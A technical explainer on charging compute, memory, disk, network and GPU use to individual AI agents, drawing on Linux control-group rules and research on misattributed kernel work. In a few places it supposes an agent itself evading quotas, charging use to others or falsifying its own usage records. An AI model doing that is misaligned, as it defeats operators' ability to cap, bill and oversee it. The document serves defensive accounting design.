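# Tying compute, network and storage use to the AI agent responsible when limits are evaded

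## What it means to charge resource use to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model for its next choice. These actions use processor time, memory, network traffic, storage and paid services. Charging that use to an agent means measuring it and recording which agent caused it, so that an operator can bill for it, cap it or find out why it rose. Computers and cloud services already measure a great deal of resource use, but they usually attribute it to a program, a customer or an access key, and seldom to an agent.

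### Agents, tool calls and sub-agents

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, tool calls and context (the text the model is working from). Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare instances to the numbered processes of an operating system, because many can run from the same software and each can behave differently or serve a different user. They add that a provider can batch model calls from several instances on one piece of hardware, so an instance may not have any hardware to itself.

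A tool call is an agent's request to run a program or use a service. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how tool calls work in coding agents. The model produces a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software, often called the harness, reads the request, starts a new process to run the tool, and returns the output to the model. The operating system therefore deals with the harness and the processes it starts, and the harness does not have to give it the agent's name.

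A sub-agent is an agent instance that another agent starts to do part of its task. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes it as an isolated instance that has its own context and returns only its result. It may still share a machine with its parent, since Anthropic's documentation says that sub-agents work within a single session. Zheng and colleagues measured Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running each task in one container. With one of the two models they tried, sub-agents accounted for 17.3% of all tool time, but the container's totals covered parent and sub-agents together.

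### The machines and accounts that agents share

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and does work for other programs, such as reading a disk or receiving network traffic. A process is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number. Linux can place processes in a control group, or cgroup, and count and limit their resource use together. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation, describes a hierarchy in which one group can sit inside another.

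A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the system, including its own files, but shares the host machine's kernel with other containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Operators commonly run an agent's tool calls inside one or the other and call it a sandbox.

Many sandboxes share one machine because each is idle much of the time. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two sandboxes that each need a processor every other second and wait for the model in between, so one processor can serve both. Their scheduler got 3.8 to 10 times as much work through a machine as fixed reservations did. In their tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for agents, sandbox processor time and memory made up 16.4% of total running cost with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna.

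Agents also use services beyond the machine through a cloud account, which is the customer record that the provider bills. A program gains access by presenting a credential, such as a key or signed token. A quota is a limit on use that an operator or provider sets for a control group, credential, project or account. To set a quota for a single agent, an operator needs to give that agent its own control group, credential, project or account.

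### Metering, attribution and enforcement

Metering measures how much of a resource a workload used. Attribution assigns that use to the party that caused it. Enforcement applies a limit by slowing, refusing or stopping further use. A system can do any one of these well and the others badly.

Suppose ten agent instances run in one control group with a 64-gigabyte memory limit. The kernel can measure the group's total use and enforce the limit, but the total does not show which instance used most of the memory. If one instance reaches the limit by itself, the limit restricts all ten. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) points out a different weakness in cloud bills, which can arrive weeks after the work, when an operator can allocate the cost but can no longer prevent it.

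### Why the protected unit need not be the charged unit

A resource principal is the entity to which a system charges resource use. In a traditional operating system, this is the process. The process is also the unit of protection, which keeps one program from interfering with another. *Resource Containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) argues that these two roles are separate and that an operating system should not require the same unit to serve both.

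Their main example was a web server. To save overhead, fast servers of the time ran as a single process that could manage thousands of connections. This was sensible for protection, since the same program handled every connection, but it meant the kernel charged all the resource use to one process, however unequal the connections were. When a page had to be built on demand, the server passed the request to a helper program, and the kernel charged the two processes separately for work on the same request.

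Work inside the kernel made matters worse. When network traffic arrived, most systems interrupted the running process to handle it, then charged the time to that "unlucky process" or to no process at all.

Banga and colleagues measured how fast a server delivered ordinary pages while helper programs, each needing about two seconds of processor time, ran alongside it. With four helpers running, the main server got only 40% of the processor and delivered ordinary pages at 44% of its maximum rate. Its share was slightly too high because the kernel had not charged it for all of its network traffic. When the researchers corrected only this error, the rate for ordinary pages fell further. The kernel now charged processes accurately, but the operator cared about requests.

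Their remedy was the resource container, an account inside the kernel for one activity, which is different from what is now called a container. A server creates one for each connection and switches accounts when it switches connections. The kernel then charges all work to the current account, including work it does itself. Helper programs can join the account of the request they serve. In tests that capped all helpers together at 30% or 10% of the processor, the kernel held the cap almost exactly, and the server delivered ordinary pages at a nearly constant rate as helper requests rose from one to five. Switching accounts took about one microsecond, compared with 338 microseconds of processor time to serve a request.

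In this design, the application chooses which account to charge. Banga and colleagues note that a practical version would need rules about who may use which account, but they leave those rules out for lack of space. The omission matters little for a web server with one owner, but where agents work for different people, a program can charge its resource use to somebody else's account.

The distinction between a unit of protection and an activity applies directly to AI agents. An agent that builds a program and runs its tests may start dozens of processes. Each process is a separate unit of protection, but together they are one activity, and putting them all in one control group gives a usable total of their resource use.

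A shared browser, database or package store is in the position of the web server. It runs as one process or a few, works for many agents, and the kernel charges the service. Control groups as a rule handle whole processes, so they can add processes together but cannot divide one process among the agents it serves. To divide it, the service has to record which agent made each request and what the request cost. (The next section sets out the detailed charging rules.)

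### Following one tool call through the records

Suppose an agent instance is fixing a software bug. It requests a run of the test suite, and the tests copy a large file to cloud storage.

The harness starts a process, and the kernel assigns it a number and counts its processor time. The process normally begins in its parent's control group, so its usage also counts toward the group's totals. The container management software records which named container the group belongs to. When the tests upload the file, they present a credential, and the storage provider can log that credential with the number of bytes. The provider then bills the cloud account that the credential belongs to.

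None of these records has to name the agent. To trace them to an agent instance, an investigator needs a log from the harness, or from the system that launched it, showing which instance held that container and credential at that time. Another record must link the instance to a person or organisation that is accountable for it.

Processor time and memory are billed through the rented machine, often at the same price whether the machine is busy or idle. The upload is billed through the credential. To find the full cost of the tool call, an investigator has to trace both sets of records and link them to the same agent instance.

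| Link | What it identifies | How it goes missing or becomes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Process | One running program | It ends between two periodic measurements, or a shared service does the work in its own process |
| Control group | Processes that the kernel counts together | Some kernel work falls outside the group, or several agent instances run inside it |
| Container | One sandbox on one machine | A parent and its sub-agents share it, or the operator reuses it without logging when |
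| Credential | A key or token | Several agents hold the same one |
| Cloud account | A paying customer | A whole team runs its agents under it |
| Agent instance | One running copy with one task | No log ties it to its container and credential |
| Responsible person | Whoever answers for the agent | One agent serves many users, and the log omits who set the task |

Resource use cannot be attributed to an agent if any link between the two is missing. A shared link has nearly the same effect. If five instances use one key, the provider's total for the key may be right, but any split among the five is a guess without another record of how much each one used.

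AI agents often share a credential. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) notes that the tokens programs use to reach online services usually identify only a user or a device, and that user accounts separate the AI systems of different users but not several systems belonging to one user. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, is meant to address the same problem, that without metering tied to identity, costs are assigned to keys rather than to the agents or people using them. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) observes that several agents may share one device while one agent uses several devices and network connections at once, so someone has to reconcile the usage records from all of them.

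A complete chain still leaves a choice about whom to charge. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports no settled view on whether an action belongs to the human operator, the agent instance or a short-lived identity for the task. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, proposes recording who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, with what tool and under whose authority. These can be different parties. If a user's agent starts a sub-agent that runs an expensive job, a record that names all of them lets an engineer trace the fault to the sub-agent and the finance department charge the user.

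### Three ways attribution fails

Resource use is uncounted when it appears in nobody's total. For example, an agent may reach a paid service by a route the operator does not meter, or the kernel may do work that it charges to no process.

Misattribution is charging use to a party that did not cause it, such as charging one process for the handling of another program's network traffic. It can be harder to notice than uncounted use because the overall total is still correct.

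Resource use is unmatched when the provider charges the correct key or account but nothing connects the charge to an agent instance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which investigators have found the agent at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable person or organisation. It lists three causes: shared credentials, agents that serve several users without a record of who set each task, and identity systems that do not link agents to owners. Sub-agents that keep running after an operator stops their parent can produce unmatched use if the parent was their only recorded link to a task.

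Uncharged work is work done on behalf of a process but not counted against its control group. It is misattribution if another party is charged for it, and uncounted use if no one is.

Acharya's list of problems in AI cost accounting fits these categories fairly well. Calls that bypass every metering point are uncounted in the operator's records, although the provider may still bill for them. Use is unmatched when identifying information is lost between two services. Use of a shared pool of hardware is also unmatched unless someone divides it by a rule, and a bad rule causes misattribution. His remaining problem, the late invoice, is one of timing.

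### Accident, poor configuration and deliberate evasion

The same failure can have different causes. In an accident, the system works as designed but still charges the wrong party, as with the interrupted process. Under poor configuration, the system can attribute use correctly but the operator has not set it up to do so, for instance because twenty agents share one key. In deliberate evasion, someone arranges for use to go uncounted or to be charged to another party. Quota evasion means using more than a quota allows in either of these ways. The evader may be the person running the agent, an outsider who has gained influence over it, or the agent itself in pursuit of its task. The numbers in a usage record may look the same in all three cases, so showing intent requires other evidence.

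How far to trust a record of resource use depends on whether its errors are accidental or deliberate. If a meter takes a reading every second and misses some short processes, an operator can estimate how much it misses and allow for it. That estimate no longer holds if a party trying to avoid charges concentrates its use in whatever the meter misses. Similarly, an agent's name in a log is good evidence against an accidental mix-up, but not against deception by an agent that can write the name itself.

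In an early example from 1999, Banga and colleagues flooded their web server with bogus connection requests. The unmodified system did almost no useful work at about 10,000 requests a second. With resource containers, the server could assign traffic from the offending addresses to a low-priority account, and it kept about 73% of its normal throughput at 70,000 requests a second. The researchers state that this defence works only if the network rejects forged source addresses. Otherwise, the attacker decides which account the flood is assigned to.

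The same distinction helps explain why recent assessments of agent identity differ. Reid and colleagues think mature standards can already close the gaps between agents and accountable owners, at least where one organisation governs every agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to judge identity schemes for agents, and listed resistance to tampering or circumvention among the problems still to address. Within one organisation, a missing owner is largely a configuration problem, which the organisation can fix by giving each agent a named owner and its own credential (a "workload identity" in the standards). Tampering requires further safeguards, because the record has to stay reliable even when the party it describes tries to alter it.

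## What Linux documentation says is charged to a control group

*Control Group v2*, the kernel's documentation for control groups, explains what each counter should record. It is dated 2015, but developers must update it whenever the design changes, so it describes current behaviour. It is good evidence of what the counters are meant to do, but only experiments can show how closely they do it on a busy machine. Heo admits some gaps, calling the tracking of memory "not completely water-tight".

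Every process belongs to exactly one control group, and a group's totals include those of any groups inside it. New processes start in their parent's group, so everything a harness launches normally starts in the harness's group. The exception is work that the agent requests from a service already running elsewhere. If the agent uses a tool call to make a background service start a program, the new process starts in the service's group.

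The kernel handles each kind of resource through a separate component called a controller. The table lists the main rules and includes two resources that have no controller.

| Resource | Unit | Group that the kernel charges | When the charge ends | Can the kernel enforce a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Microseconds | The group of the running process | Never (running total) | Yes, for ordinary processes |
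| Memory | Bytes | The group that first brought the memory in | When the kernel releases the memory | Yes, with brief overruns |
| Disk input and output | Bytes and operations, per device | The group that made the request or, for delayed writes, the group assigned to the file | Never (running total) | Yes, as a rate |
| Process count | Processes and threads | The group they belong to | When they have exited and the system has cleared their records | Yes, by refusing new ones |
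| Device memory | Bytes, per memory region | The group that allocated it | When the program or driver frees it | Yes, if the device's driver supports it |
| Network traffic | None | None | – | No |
| GPU computing time | None | None | – | No |

### Processor time and process counts

The processor counter adds up how long a group's processes run, split between time spent on their own code and time spent on work the kernel does at their request. It counts whether or not the operator has enabled the processor controller. It does not account for clock speed, so two agents with equal charges may have received different amounts of computing.

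An operator can divide processor time by weight, which gives each busy group a share, or set a ceiling, which pauses a group once it has used its allowance for the current period. The ceiling covers fewer processes than the counter because it applies to processes under Linux's ordinary scheduler (the part of the kernel that decides what runs next) but not to real-time processes, which run ahead of the others. Programs normally need special permission to run in real time, so an operator can close this gap by withholding that permission.

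Custom schedulers raise a similar problem. Operators can write their own in eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* that the October 2026 release lets individual control groups have their own eBPF scheduling policies. According to Heo, a ceiling or weight affects processes under such a scheduler only if the scheduler's author wrote code to handle it. The kernel counts the processes' time either way.

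The same release changed how the ordinary scheduler divides time between groups. *Linux 7.3 released, speeds up ext4 & low-VRAM AMD GPUs* (Sneddon, 2026) describes a new default mode and an option to restore the old behaviour. In one developer's test with eight heavy background processes running, a game's lowest frame rate rose from 3.8 to 20.6 frames per second. The same weights may therefore give agents different shares after an operator upgrades.

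The kernel also records how long a limit has delayed a group, but the main record counts only delay from the group's own limit. If several sub-agents have groups inside a capped parent group, their main records can show no delay while the parent's limit is slowing all of them. An operator investigating a slow agent needs the separate local record, which includes delay caused by limits on the groups above it.

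Unlike most resources, processor time and process counts can also be divided within a single process. A process can contain several threads, each running part of the program, and an operator can place threads in different groups for these two controllers. A shared service that gave each agent its own thread could therefore get a separate processor total for each agent. The service's memory and disk use would still be charged to one group, so this solves only part of the shared-browser problem.

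The process controller counts threads as well as processes. It exists because a program that keeps starting copies of itself can use up the machine's process IDs before it reaches a memory limit. Once the count reaches the group's limit, the kernel refuses to create more. The count can exceed the limit if an operator lowers the limit or moves extra processes into the group, but a program cannot exceed it by starting new ones. The controller records the current count and the highest count reached. Neither count shows how many tool calls an agent has made, since one call may start many processes that finish quickly.

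### Who owns a piece of memory

The kernel manages memory in small blocks called pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. A group's memory total covers its programs' own data, file contents that the kernel keeps in memory to avoid rereading the disk, various kernel records, and buffers for network connections.

When a process needs a new page of memory, the kernel allocates it and charges it to the process's group. The charge stays with that group until the kernel releases the page, either because nothing uses it any more or to free up memory. If a process in another group uses the same page in the meantime, the kernel doesn't charge that group. If the first process moves to a different group, the charge stays with the original group.

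This last rule affects how operators should launch agents. If a harness loads 500 megabytes of data in a common start-up group and then moves to its own group, the 500 megabytes stay charged to the start-up group for as long as they remain in memory. Heo discourages moving processes for this reason and because moves are slow. He advises operators to place each workload in its group once, at the start.

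When several groups use the same memory, the documentation describes which group is charged as "in-deterministic". Almasry (2021), in *Deterministic charging of shared memory*, explained that the first process to use the memory is charged, which makes the memory use of programs that share data hard to predict. Almasry proposed a fixed rule instead, but the current documentation still describes the older behaviour.

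Heo expects shared memory to end up, over time, charged to a group that has enough allowance to hold it. When a group is short of memory, the kernel takes back some of its cached pages. The next group to read those files loads the pages again and is charged for them. If that group has a high limit, the pages tend to stay charged to it. On a machine running many agents, the one with the largest allowance is therefore likely to accumulate charges for files that all of them use, and an agent that always reads after the others may be charged for very little.

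A program that has read many files which other groups will need can partly correct the charge by telling the kernel that it no longer needs them cached, so that the next users take it over. This works only if the program cooperates. An operator could also load common files from a dedicated group, which would keep those pages out of any one agent's total for as long as they stayed in memory.

Cached files can remain in memory after an operator deletes a short-lived agent's group. Song, in the kernel patch *mm: memcontrol*, explains that these pages used to keep the deleted group in kernel memory until the pages were reclaimed, which wasted memory when groups were created and deleted quickly. *Eliminate Dying Memory Cgroup* (2026), the patch series that includes Song's patch, was meant to fix this by moving a deleted group's pages to its parent group. Morton (2026), in a reply to the series,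 planned to send it into Linux 7.1, and by July Qi Zheng (2026) was repairing a bug in the new code with the patch *mm: mglru*.

This change makes the kernel tidier but does not help with attribution. The parent's total stays the same because it already included the child's pages, but the link between those pages and the finished agent is lost. A harness that needs an agent's final figures has to read them before it deletes the group.

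An operator can set a hard limit on a group's memory. When the group reaches it, the kernel first tries to reclaim pages from the group and, if this fails, kills one of its processes. The operator can have the kernel kill the whole group instead, which avoids leaving an agent half running. The operator can also set a softer limit, above which the kernel slows the group's processes and reclaims its memory without killing anything. Memory use can temporarily exceed either limit.

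By default, the memory total leaves out the huge pages that some programs use. These are much larger than ordinary pages and come from a pool that the machine sets aside. The operator can have the total include them, or can limit them through a separate controller.

### Delayed disk writes

Reads are fairly simple to attribute, because the kernel charges the group whose request goes to the disk. When a group reads a file that is already in memory, there is no disk read to charge.

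When a program writes to a file, the kernel usually marks the affected pages in memory as changed and lets the program carry on. It copies those pages to disk later, by which time the program may have exited, so it needs a record of which control group to charge for the write. It keeps that record per file, whereas it tracks memory ownership per page.

The kernel assigns each file to one control group at a time and charges that group for all delayed writes to the file. Some of the changed pages may belong to other groups, because those groups brought them into memory. The kernel continuously tracks such pages, and if another group accounts for the majority of them over a period, it reassigns the file to that group.

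This works well for a file with one main writer, even if that writer changes, but badly when several groups write to the file at the same time. Heo warns that "a significant portion of IOs are likely to be attributed incorrectly" then, and recommends avoiding such use. The documentation gives no percentage, since the size of the error depends on how much each group writes. Memory ownership would not be reliable either, because two groups may change the same page and only the first to use it owns it.

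The filesystem, the software that arranges files on a disk, must also support this accounting. The documentation lists ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and xfs as supporting it. On any other filesystem, the kernel charges all delayed writes to the root group, which sits at the top of the hierarchy and holds usage the kernel cannot assign to any other group. The root group is exempt from limits, so these writes count toward neither the agent's total nor its write limit.

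If the filesystem supports it, the kernel can limit a group's delayed writes by restricting how much changed data may wait in memory and slowing the programs that produce it when the disk cannot keep up or the group has reached its write limit. Swapping (moving memory contents to disk) and updates to the filesystem's own records can be too urgent to delay because other groups may be waiting for them. One of the disk controllers lets this work proceed, charges it to the group responsible and then delays that group's processes by up to a second at a time.

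### Two agents, one set of files and one log

Suppose agents A and B run in separate control groups on a machine with an ext4 filesystem. Each has 1 GB of private data, and both use the same 2 GB of program files throughout their work. A starts slightly earlier and loads 1.6 GB of these files into memory, and B loads the remaining 0.4 GB. Both also write steadily to one log. A writes 0.6 GB and B writes 0.4 GB. A owns the log from the start, and the kernel does not switch ownership to B because A writes the majority. Nothing leaves memory during the run.

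| | Charged to A | Charged to B | What each agent caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory | 1.0 GB | 1.0 GB | 1.0 GB each |
| Shared files in memory | 1.6 GB | 0.4 GB | Each needed all 2.0 GB |
| Log pages in memory | 0.6 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.6 GB and 0.4 GB |
| Total memory | 3.2 GB | 1.8 GB | See below |
| Disk reads | 1.6 GB | 0.4 GB | Each needed all 2.0 GB |
| Disk writes | 1.0 GB | 0 GB | 0.6 GB and 0.4 GB |

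The machine's totals are right, at 5 GB held in memory, 2 GB read and 1 GB written, but they are divided wrongly between the agents. A is charged for two thirds more data than it wrote, and B appears to have written nothing to the disk.

The log has a correct charge, which the kernel failed to record. The shared files could defensibly be charged in at least three ways. Charging each agent for what it would have needed alone gives 2 GB each. An even split gives 1 GB each. Charging each agent for the memory that removing it would have saved gives zero, because the other still needed the files. The recorded split of 1.6 GB to 0.4 GB reflects only which agent read which file first, and it could have been reversed if B had started earlier, with no change in the work.

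The division also affects enforcement. With a limit of 3 GB for each agent, A would reach its limit during this run and B would not, although their needs are nearly the same. The kernel would then drop some of A's cached pages. If B later needed those pages, the kernel would read them from the disk again and charge B for both the read and the memory.

An operator can fix the log by giving each agent its own file, or by having a logging service write for both agents and record how much each one sent. On a filesystem that doesn't support this accounting, the kernel would charge the 1 GB of delayed writes to the root group and none to either agent.

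### Graphics processors and network traffic

A graphics processor (GPU), which can also run AI models, has its own memory and computing time. Linux can now account for the memory. Ripard (2025) submitted a device-memory controller for inclusion in the kernel in January 2025, along with support in an Intel graphics driver. The controller counts bytes for each region of device memory and accepts the same kinds of limit and protection as the ordinary memory controller.

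Sneddon explains that the kernel at first handed out graphics memory first come, first served, so a program that started late could be pushed into slower system memory. Vaughan-Nichols notes that this could happen even to a program with a configured protection. Linux 7.3 can evict unprotected data to make room for the protected program.

Data that can move between graphics memory and system memory may also involve two controllers. In *cgroup/dmem*, Chanudet (2026) proposed letting an administrator charge device memory to the ordinary memory total as well. Until the documentation lists this option, an operator should treat an agent's memory total and its device-memory total as separate figures.

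GPU computing time has no controller. Tvrtko Ursulin's *DRM scheduling cgroup controller* describes several attempts to add one, beginning in 2018. In his design, the kernel periodically compares each program's GPU time with its group's budget and tells the graphics driver which programs are over budget, and the driver decides how to respond. In a test with a game in the background, lowering the game's weight raised a browser's frame rate from about 48 to 60 frames per second. On AMD hardware, the results changed in the right direction but not in proportion to the weights, and the check ran only every two seconds. According to draft documentation in *cgroup/drm*, each driver would have to opt in, and the controller would work as expected only on machines with a single GPU.

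Even measuring GPU time is awkward, according to Ursulin's *drm/sched: Account entity GPU time* (2026), because by the time the kernel has an accurate run time for a job, it may no longer be able to trace the job to the queue that submitted it. Ursulin fixes this with a small record that the job and the queue share, which remains after either is gone. The fix was part of a project to share GPUs more fairly between programs. According to Igalia's *Linux 7.2 Released* (2026), the fair policy shipped in August 2026 but stayed off by default after a late report of a fault.

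That policy works between programs and does not add up use by control group. In a reply to the eighth version of the controller proposal, Krummrich (2025) thought the basic interface was sound but wanted GPU makers to explain their plans first, because some GPUs do their own scheduling in built-in software. Even with a controller, the GPU time used by a model server that several agents share would be charged to the server's group.

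Network traffic is not charged to a control group either. Heo's list of controllers includes one for RDMA, which lets machines access each other's memory directly, but that controller counts the connections' handles and objects, not the bytes sent. The memory total includes buffers for ordinary network connections, but these hold only the data that is waiting, so an agent could upload a terabyte through a small buffer with little effect on its memory charge. Operators who want to measure traffic by group have to add their own tools, for example eBPF programs. Experiments also show that much of the processor time the kernel spends on incoming traffic can be left out of the charge to the group that receives the data.

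### What container limits add

Container software such as Docker normally gives each container its own control group and turns the operator's limits into settings on that group. A container's memory limit is therefore its control group's limit, and the same charging rules apply. Containers started from the same image commonly share its files in the host's memory, so the example of A and B also applies to them.

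The container software gives each container a name that people can recognise and often its own virtual network connection. The connection's byte counters fill part of the gap in network records, but they cover the container as a whole and miss traffic that a shared service sends for it.

A container's limits also apply to anything it creates inside itself. An operator can let a harness make groups for its sub-agents and divide its allowance among them, and the container's total and limit still cover everything. Heo states that nothing in these groups can escape the restrictions set above them. If the operator has denied the harness access to the rest of the hierarchy, the harness cannot move processes into or out of its own part. To divide memory or disk use among sub-agents, the harness must put itself in a separate subgroup, because a group with limits on its children cannot hold processes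 of its own. This also separates the harness's use from that of the sub-agents.

A process inside a container can usually see only its own part of the control group hierarchy, and its own group may look like the top. This keeps information about the host private, but a log written inside the container may not identify the container. An operator who wants to match the log to the container has to record the link from outside.

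### What changes with a virtual machine for each agent

A virtual machine on Linux runs as a process on the host, and the operator can place that process in a control group. The agent's programs and the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, both run inside that process. When the guest kernel handles network traffic, caches a file or performs a delayed write, the processor time and memory it uses count towards the virtual machine's total on the host. In a container, the host's kernel does this work and may charge some of it to another control group or to the root group.

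Giving A and B each a virtual machine would make the ownership of shared files clearer but use more memory, because each guest would keep its own copy of the 2 GB of program files. With separate logs, and ignoring the memory that the guest kernels need, the host would charge 3.6 GB to A and 3.4 GB to B. These figures match what each agent needs when it runs alone, but the host would hold 7 GB instead of 5 GB. The totals can also lag behind actual use, because a guest that has finished with some memory may not return it to the host straight away.

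Accounting for delayed writes improves for a similar reason. A virtual disk is often a file on the host, and if only one virtual machine writes to it, the rule of one owner per file charges those writes correctly. The host's filesystem still has to support this accounting.

The host records only one total for everything inside the guest virtual machine. If several sub-agents share the machine, measuring each one's use requires control groups inside it, and the guest kernel keeps those records. An agent with administrator rights in the guest could change the groups or the records, so they are weaker evidence than the host's total when someone may be hiding use.

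The host still passes network traffic to and from the guest, carries out its disk requests and maintains the tables that map its memory. Heo lists those tables as part of a group's total, but there is no equivalent assurance for the network and disk work. If the virtual machine's own process does that work, the kernel charges the process's group, but if a shared network or storage service does it for many machines, the kernel charges the service.

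## Experiments on work done for a container but charged elsewhere

Linux accounts for processor time well when a process runs its own code or makes a system call. Work on incoming network traffic is harder to charge to the right container because the kernel still handles it by interrupting whichever process is running, as in the systems that Banga and colleagues studied. Researchers have measured how much processor time the kernel therefore charges to the wrong container or to none. They have also built fixes, but the standard kernel includes only some of them.

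### Why one container's packets use another's time

When packets arrive, the network card sends the processor an interrupt, a signal that makes it stop its current work. The kernel does a small part of the job at once. It then does the longer part, checking the packets and passing them to the right program, in what Linux calls a soft interrupt. The interrupted process has to wait for both parts. If packets keep coming, the kernel leaves the rest to the processor's own background thread.

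By default, the kernel charges the soft interrupt's time to the process that was interrupted, and so to that process's control group. The background thread belongs to the host, so its time isn't counted in any container's total. The kernel charges the receiving container only for the last step, when one of the container's processes collects the data.

The resulting figures can be badly wrong, as a test in Ahern's *The CPU Cost of Networking on a Host* shows. Ahern directed all of one virtual machine's traffic to a single processor and ran a calculation benchmark on that processor. On a nearly idle machine, the benchmark got its full 10 seconds of processor time in each 10-second run. With one stream of incoming traffic, a standard monitoring tool showed the benchmark using 99% of the processor, but the benchmark's own code ran for only 4.0 to 4.5 seconds. With two streams, the tool showed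 about 74% and the code ran for about 2 seconds. Packet handling took 55% to 80% of the processor in the runs with traffic. Linux usually spreads this work over several processors, so one process would normally lose a smaller share.

Suppose containers A and B share one processor for 10 seconds. A calculates for 5 seconds and B's own processes run for 2. The kernel spends the other 3 seconds handling B's packets, 2 of them while interrupting A and 1 in a background thread. By default, Linux charges 7 seconds to A, 2 to B and 1 to neither, so B is charged for only a fifth of the processor time although it caused half the use. If A had a limit of 6 seconds, the kernel would pause A before it finished its 5 seconds of work.

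### Iron: charging packets to the container that receives them

In *Iron*, Khalid, Rozner and colleagues (2018) built a system to correct this. They ran containers with heavy network traffic on the same server as other containers and measured how much the others slowed down. The worst slowdown was sixfold. With Iron, slowdowns stayed below 5% under both realistic and adversarial conditions.

A patent application on the same idea, *Accounting and Enforcing Non-Process Execution by Container-Based Software Receiving Data* (2019), describes how to account for incoming traffic. The system labels each packet with its destination container and records how long the kernel spends on the packet, excluding interruptions. It then adds a share of the fixed overhead, such as entering the interrupt handler and acknowledging the data, and deducts the total from the container's processor allowance for the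 current period. If a container's packets take 10 milliseconds on each of two processors, its allowance falls by 20 milliseconds. The same rule covers packets that the background thread handles, even when one run of the thread serves several containers.

Pausing a container's processes is not enough to enforce the limit, because packets for the container keep arriving. When the allowance runs out, the system also stops collecting packets from the container's receive queue until the allowance refills at the start of the next period. Meanwhile, new packets overwrite old ones in the queue before the kernel has spent much time on them. The system can also signal the sender to slow down. If there are fewer queues than containers, the busy containers get their own and the quiet ones share. Cutting off one container in a shared queue would also cut off the others using it.

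The application contains no measurements and covers several possible designs, so the 5% figure applies only to the system that Khalid and colleagues tested. A companion patent by Khalid, Felter and colleagues, *Accounting and enforcing non-process execution by container-based software transmitting data*, extends the idea to outgoing traffic. IBM later patented a less direct approach. *Limiting Container CPU Usage Based on Network Traffic* (Tang, Jing and colleagues, 2022) describes adjusting a container's processor quota according to how much traffic it has.

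### VASE: the same problem with virtual machines

Giving each agent its own virtual machine does not always ensure that the agent is charged for work done on its behalf. Xen is a hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines directly on the hardware. Its guests commonly reach the network and disks through one privileged virtual machine, the driver domain. Xen charges this work to the driver domain instead of the guests it serves.

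Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *vCPU as a Container*, measured the effect on a server with two Intel Xeon processors, one of which they left idle. They gave a single guest one processor core and recorded the whole machine's processor use over 10 seconds. When the guest did calculations or wrote to memory, total use stayed within the one core. When it sent network traffic, the driver domain used about 90% of a second core, and total use passed 170% of one core. Reading files from disk also put a significant load on the driver domain.

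One way to correct the charge is to measure a workload's resource use once and then estimate later use from the amount of data it moves. Liu and colleagues tested this by running the same network traffic beside different combinations of guests. Resource use per byte differed fourfold between two combinations that were identical except for one extra guest doing calculations. Estimates were wrong by up to 79% for network traffic and 50% for disk work.

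The VASE system reserves virtual processors in the driver domain for each guest's network and disk work. Xen already records how long each virtual processor runs, so VASE can measure each guest's use directly from those records, without tracing packets.

Some of the driver domain's work, such as operating the physical network card, serves all the guests. VASE divides this work among them in proportion to the work it can assign to each. For example, if two guests have used 4 and 6 units of their reserved time and the shared work took 5 units, VASE adds 2 and 3, for totals of 6 and 9. Xen deducts these amounts when it next refills the guests' allowances.

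Liu and colleagues tested the cap by limiting a guest to one core and having it read data from disk and send it over the network at increasing rates. Unmodified Xen let total use reach about two cores. VASE kept it to one core, which also limited the guest's traffic to 60 megabits a second. With up to eight guests, the extra accounting had a negligible effect on calculation speed. However, the driver domain needs at least four virtual processors, plus two for each guest that has one disk and one network device. A machine with 100 sandboxes would therefore need at least 204, far more than the test used.

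Liu and colleagues say the fault arises because the system uses its unit of protection as its unit of charging, the same cause that Banga and colleagues identified in 1999. Liu and colleagues corrected it inside Xen, so their fix doesn't help containers that share a Linux kernel.

### Interrupt time in recent versions of Linux

Pallipadi (2010), in *Finer granularity and task/cgroup irq time accounting*, noted that the Linux kernel reported interrupt time only for each processor as a whole, and proposed reporting it for processes and control groups too. Linux now has a build option that leaves interrupt time out of the interrupted process's charge. In the example above, this option would lower A's total from 7 seconds to the correct 5. B's total would stay at 2, and 3 seconds would belong to neither container.

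The missing time can mislead operators. Shao (2024), in the patch series *sched*, reported that enabling the option broke programs that used control group totals to judge how busy a processor was. In a later version, Shao described a service, such as the in-memory database Redis, that seemed to have spare capacity but could not take on more work. In a test that reproduced the problem, the group's total was about 55% of one processor, but the processor was full because soft interrupts used most of the rest.

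Shao proposed adding interrupt time to the interrupted group's reported total, because its processes could not progress during that time. This gives a sensible figure in Shao's test, where the interrupted group's own traffic caused the interrupts. But on a machine that several agents share, it would put A's total back to 7. Michal Koutný, another kernel developer, objected that the change went against the option's purpose and suggested reporting interrupt time separately. Shao was willing to do that.

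*Understanding Host Network Stack Latency* (Zuo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that the kernel option for keeping interrupt time out of a thread's charge is off by default and miscounts when on. The kernel updates its record of interrupt time only when a soft interrupt finishes, but it may update the running thread's charge before then. In one example, a thread does 2 units of its own work and loses 3 units to an interrupt. By default, the kernel charges it 5. With the option on, the kernel charges it 3 and undercharges the next thread by 1. The paper's patch updates both records together and charges the correct 2.

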